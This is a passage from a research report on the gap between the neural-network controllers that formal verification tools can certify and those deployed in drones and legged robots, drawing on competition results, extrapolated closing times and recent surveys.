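| Controller inputs | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Control steps per second | 50–100 | 10 | 5–10 |
| Control steps in one minute | 3,000–6,000 | 50 | 60–120 |

The gap is by far the largest for the horizon. A factor of 12 comes from comparing a minute of flight with a five-second proof, and the rest comes from the deployed controller's higher control frequency. A faster tool might extend the proof somewhat, but a drone that flies for an hour needs a proof without a time limit. The Lyapunov certificates described earlier provide such proofs, but only for flying machines with six state variables.

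### Whether a fixed list of problems explains the flat series

The verified column may contain zeros either because tools stopped improving at handling larger networks or because the competition stopped testing whether they could. Sasaki and colleagues say they reused all 12 problems in 2026 because several remain open and a stable list lets people track progress. They also suggest that larger networks, richer plants and harder specifications would help drive further development.

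JuliaReach got faster on the fixed list between 2025 and 2026, while the other three tools took about as long as the year before. JuliaReach's time fell from 232 seconds to 66 on TORA's largest controller, from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum, and from 16 seconds to 7 on Unicycle. Part of this gain reversed an earlier slowdown, because changes to the Julia compiler had made the older code considerably slower.

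The cart-pole and docking problems on the list remain unsolved, which suggests that the tools don't have much unused capacity. These failures are good evidence that long horizons and tight specifications limit the tools, but weak evidence that network size does.

Docking is the more informative case. Kresse and colleagues' proof for lookup-table controllers shows that a proof is possible with this plant and specification, so the difficulty may lie in bounding the competition's 512-neuron network. Or the repaired controllers may stay further below the limit.

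Researchers outside the competition can choose any network, but few have chosen large ones. Nath and colleagues kept their tracking controllers to at most 100 neurons. However, FABRIC's computing times barely rose when its networks grew.

A calculation can settle how much this uncertainty matters. For the parameter gap to have stayed constant since 2019, verified size must have grown by the same factor as deployed size:

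- For fast loops, tools would need to be able to verify about 330,000 parameters.
- For legged robots, they would need to be able to verify about 43 million.

The requirement for fast loops is about four times the size of FABRIC's largest network. A tool might well verify a network that large on an easy plant if someone tried, so the label "widening" is uncertain for fast loops. The requirement for legged robots is more than 500 times the size of FABRIC's largest network, and the choice of competition problems cannot plausibly understate the tools' ability by that much. The gap for vision-language-action models is larger still.

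### Years until the gap closes

If the closing rate c stays constant, the logarithm of the ratio R falls by c every year and reaches zero when the two sizes are equal. The time this takes is

years = ln(R) / c.

The formula has a meaningful answer only if c is positive, which leaves two series in the main table.

For state variables in fast loops, R is 3 and c is 0.10, so the sizes would be equal in about 11 years. But a factor-of-two error in one value could put c anywhere from 0 to 0.20, so the time could be anywhere from under six years to never. Verified state dimension has not grown since 2022, and at that rate the gap would never close.

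For control steps on legged robots over a minute of operation, R is 60 and c is 0.20, which gives 21 years. Using an hour instead multiplies R by 60 and raises the answer to 41 years, although the technology is the same. If the docking proof counts, the answers fall to about two years for a minute and nine for an hour.

The 21-year figure shows how extrapolation can go wrong. Because the verified horizon stays at 50 steps, the formula reaches equality only when a humanoid takes 50 control steps per minute. That is less than one per second, which is probably too few to keep the robot upright.

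A correct forecast for one measure would not be enough to predict when a robot becomes verifiable. A tool that could verify a tiny network on a plant with 72 state variables, or a network of 43 million parameters on a plant with two, would close the gap under one measure but still be unable to verify a humanoid.

### Published judgements from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys and papers agree that the gap is large, but they seldom say whether it is growing or shrinking. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) has the clearest statement about a trend. It says that recent advances in the expressiveness and scale of policies have "intensified this challenge", which is consistent with the negative rates for parameters.

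Their survey also suggests why closed-loop records grow slowly. Of the formal methods they tabulate, only the neural Lyapunov approach covers more than one control step. The others check a single decision of the network, which avoids accumulating errors but cannot show that a robot stays safe over time. The table somewhat understates closed-loop work, since it lists NNV as a single-step tool even though it was entered in the closed-loop competition for years.

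Manganaris and colleagues say recent work has made substantial progress on complex, high-dimensional systems, but that large policy models remain a bottleneck. They note that many tools handle only feedforward networks of modest depth, while current policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. They expect researchers to accept somewhat weaker guarantees in exchange for scale. If that happens, the number of large policies described as "verified" could rise quickly without changing any ratio calculated here.

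*Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) describes a "Safety and Verification Gap" and attributes it partly to a mismatch between how large models are trained and what physical control requires. On this view, faster tools alone would not close the gap. Current deployments manage the risk by other means, such as lower speeds, restricted areas and human supervision.

Researchers who build verification methods put more weight on the choice of method. Li and colleagues argue that older approaches scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, and that α,β-CROWN scales much better. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks, and proposes training the controller together with its certificate instead. In September 2026, Akinwande and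 colleagues made their own family of tools up to a thousand times faster, but in the same paper they still called scalability "the central obstacle".

These authors are proposing solutions or research agendas, so they have a reason to stress how much remains unsolved. The competition's organisers have less reason to, and their tone has changed. In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote that the results significantly outperformed any previous year's and that the problems and tools had advanced together. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues found the set of solved problems essentially unchanged, and the verified series shows the same slowdown.
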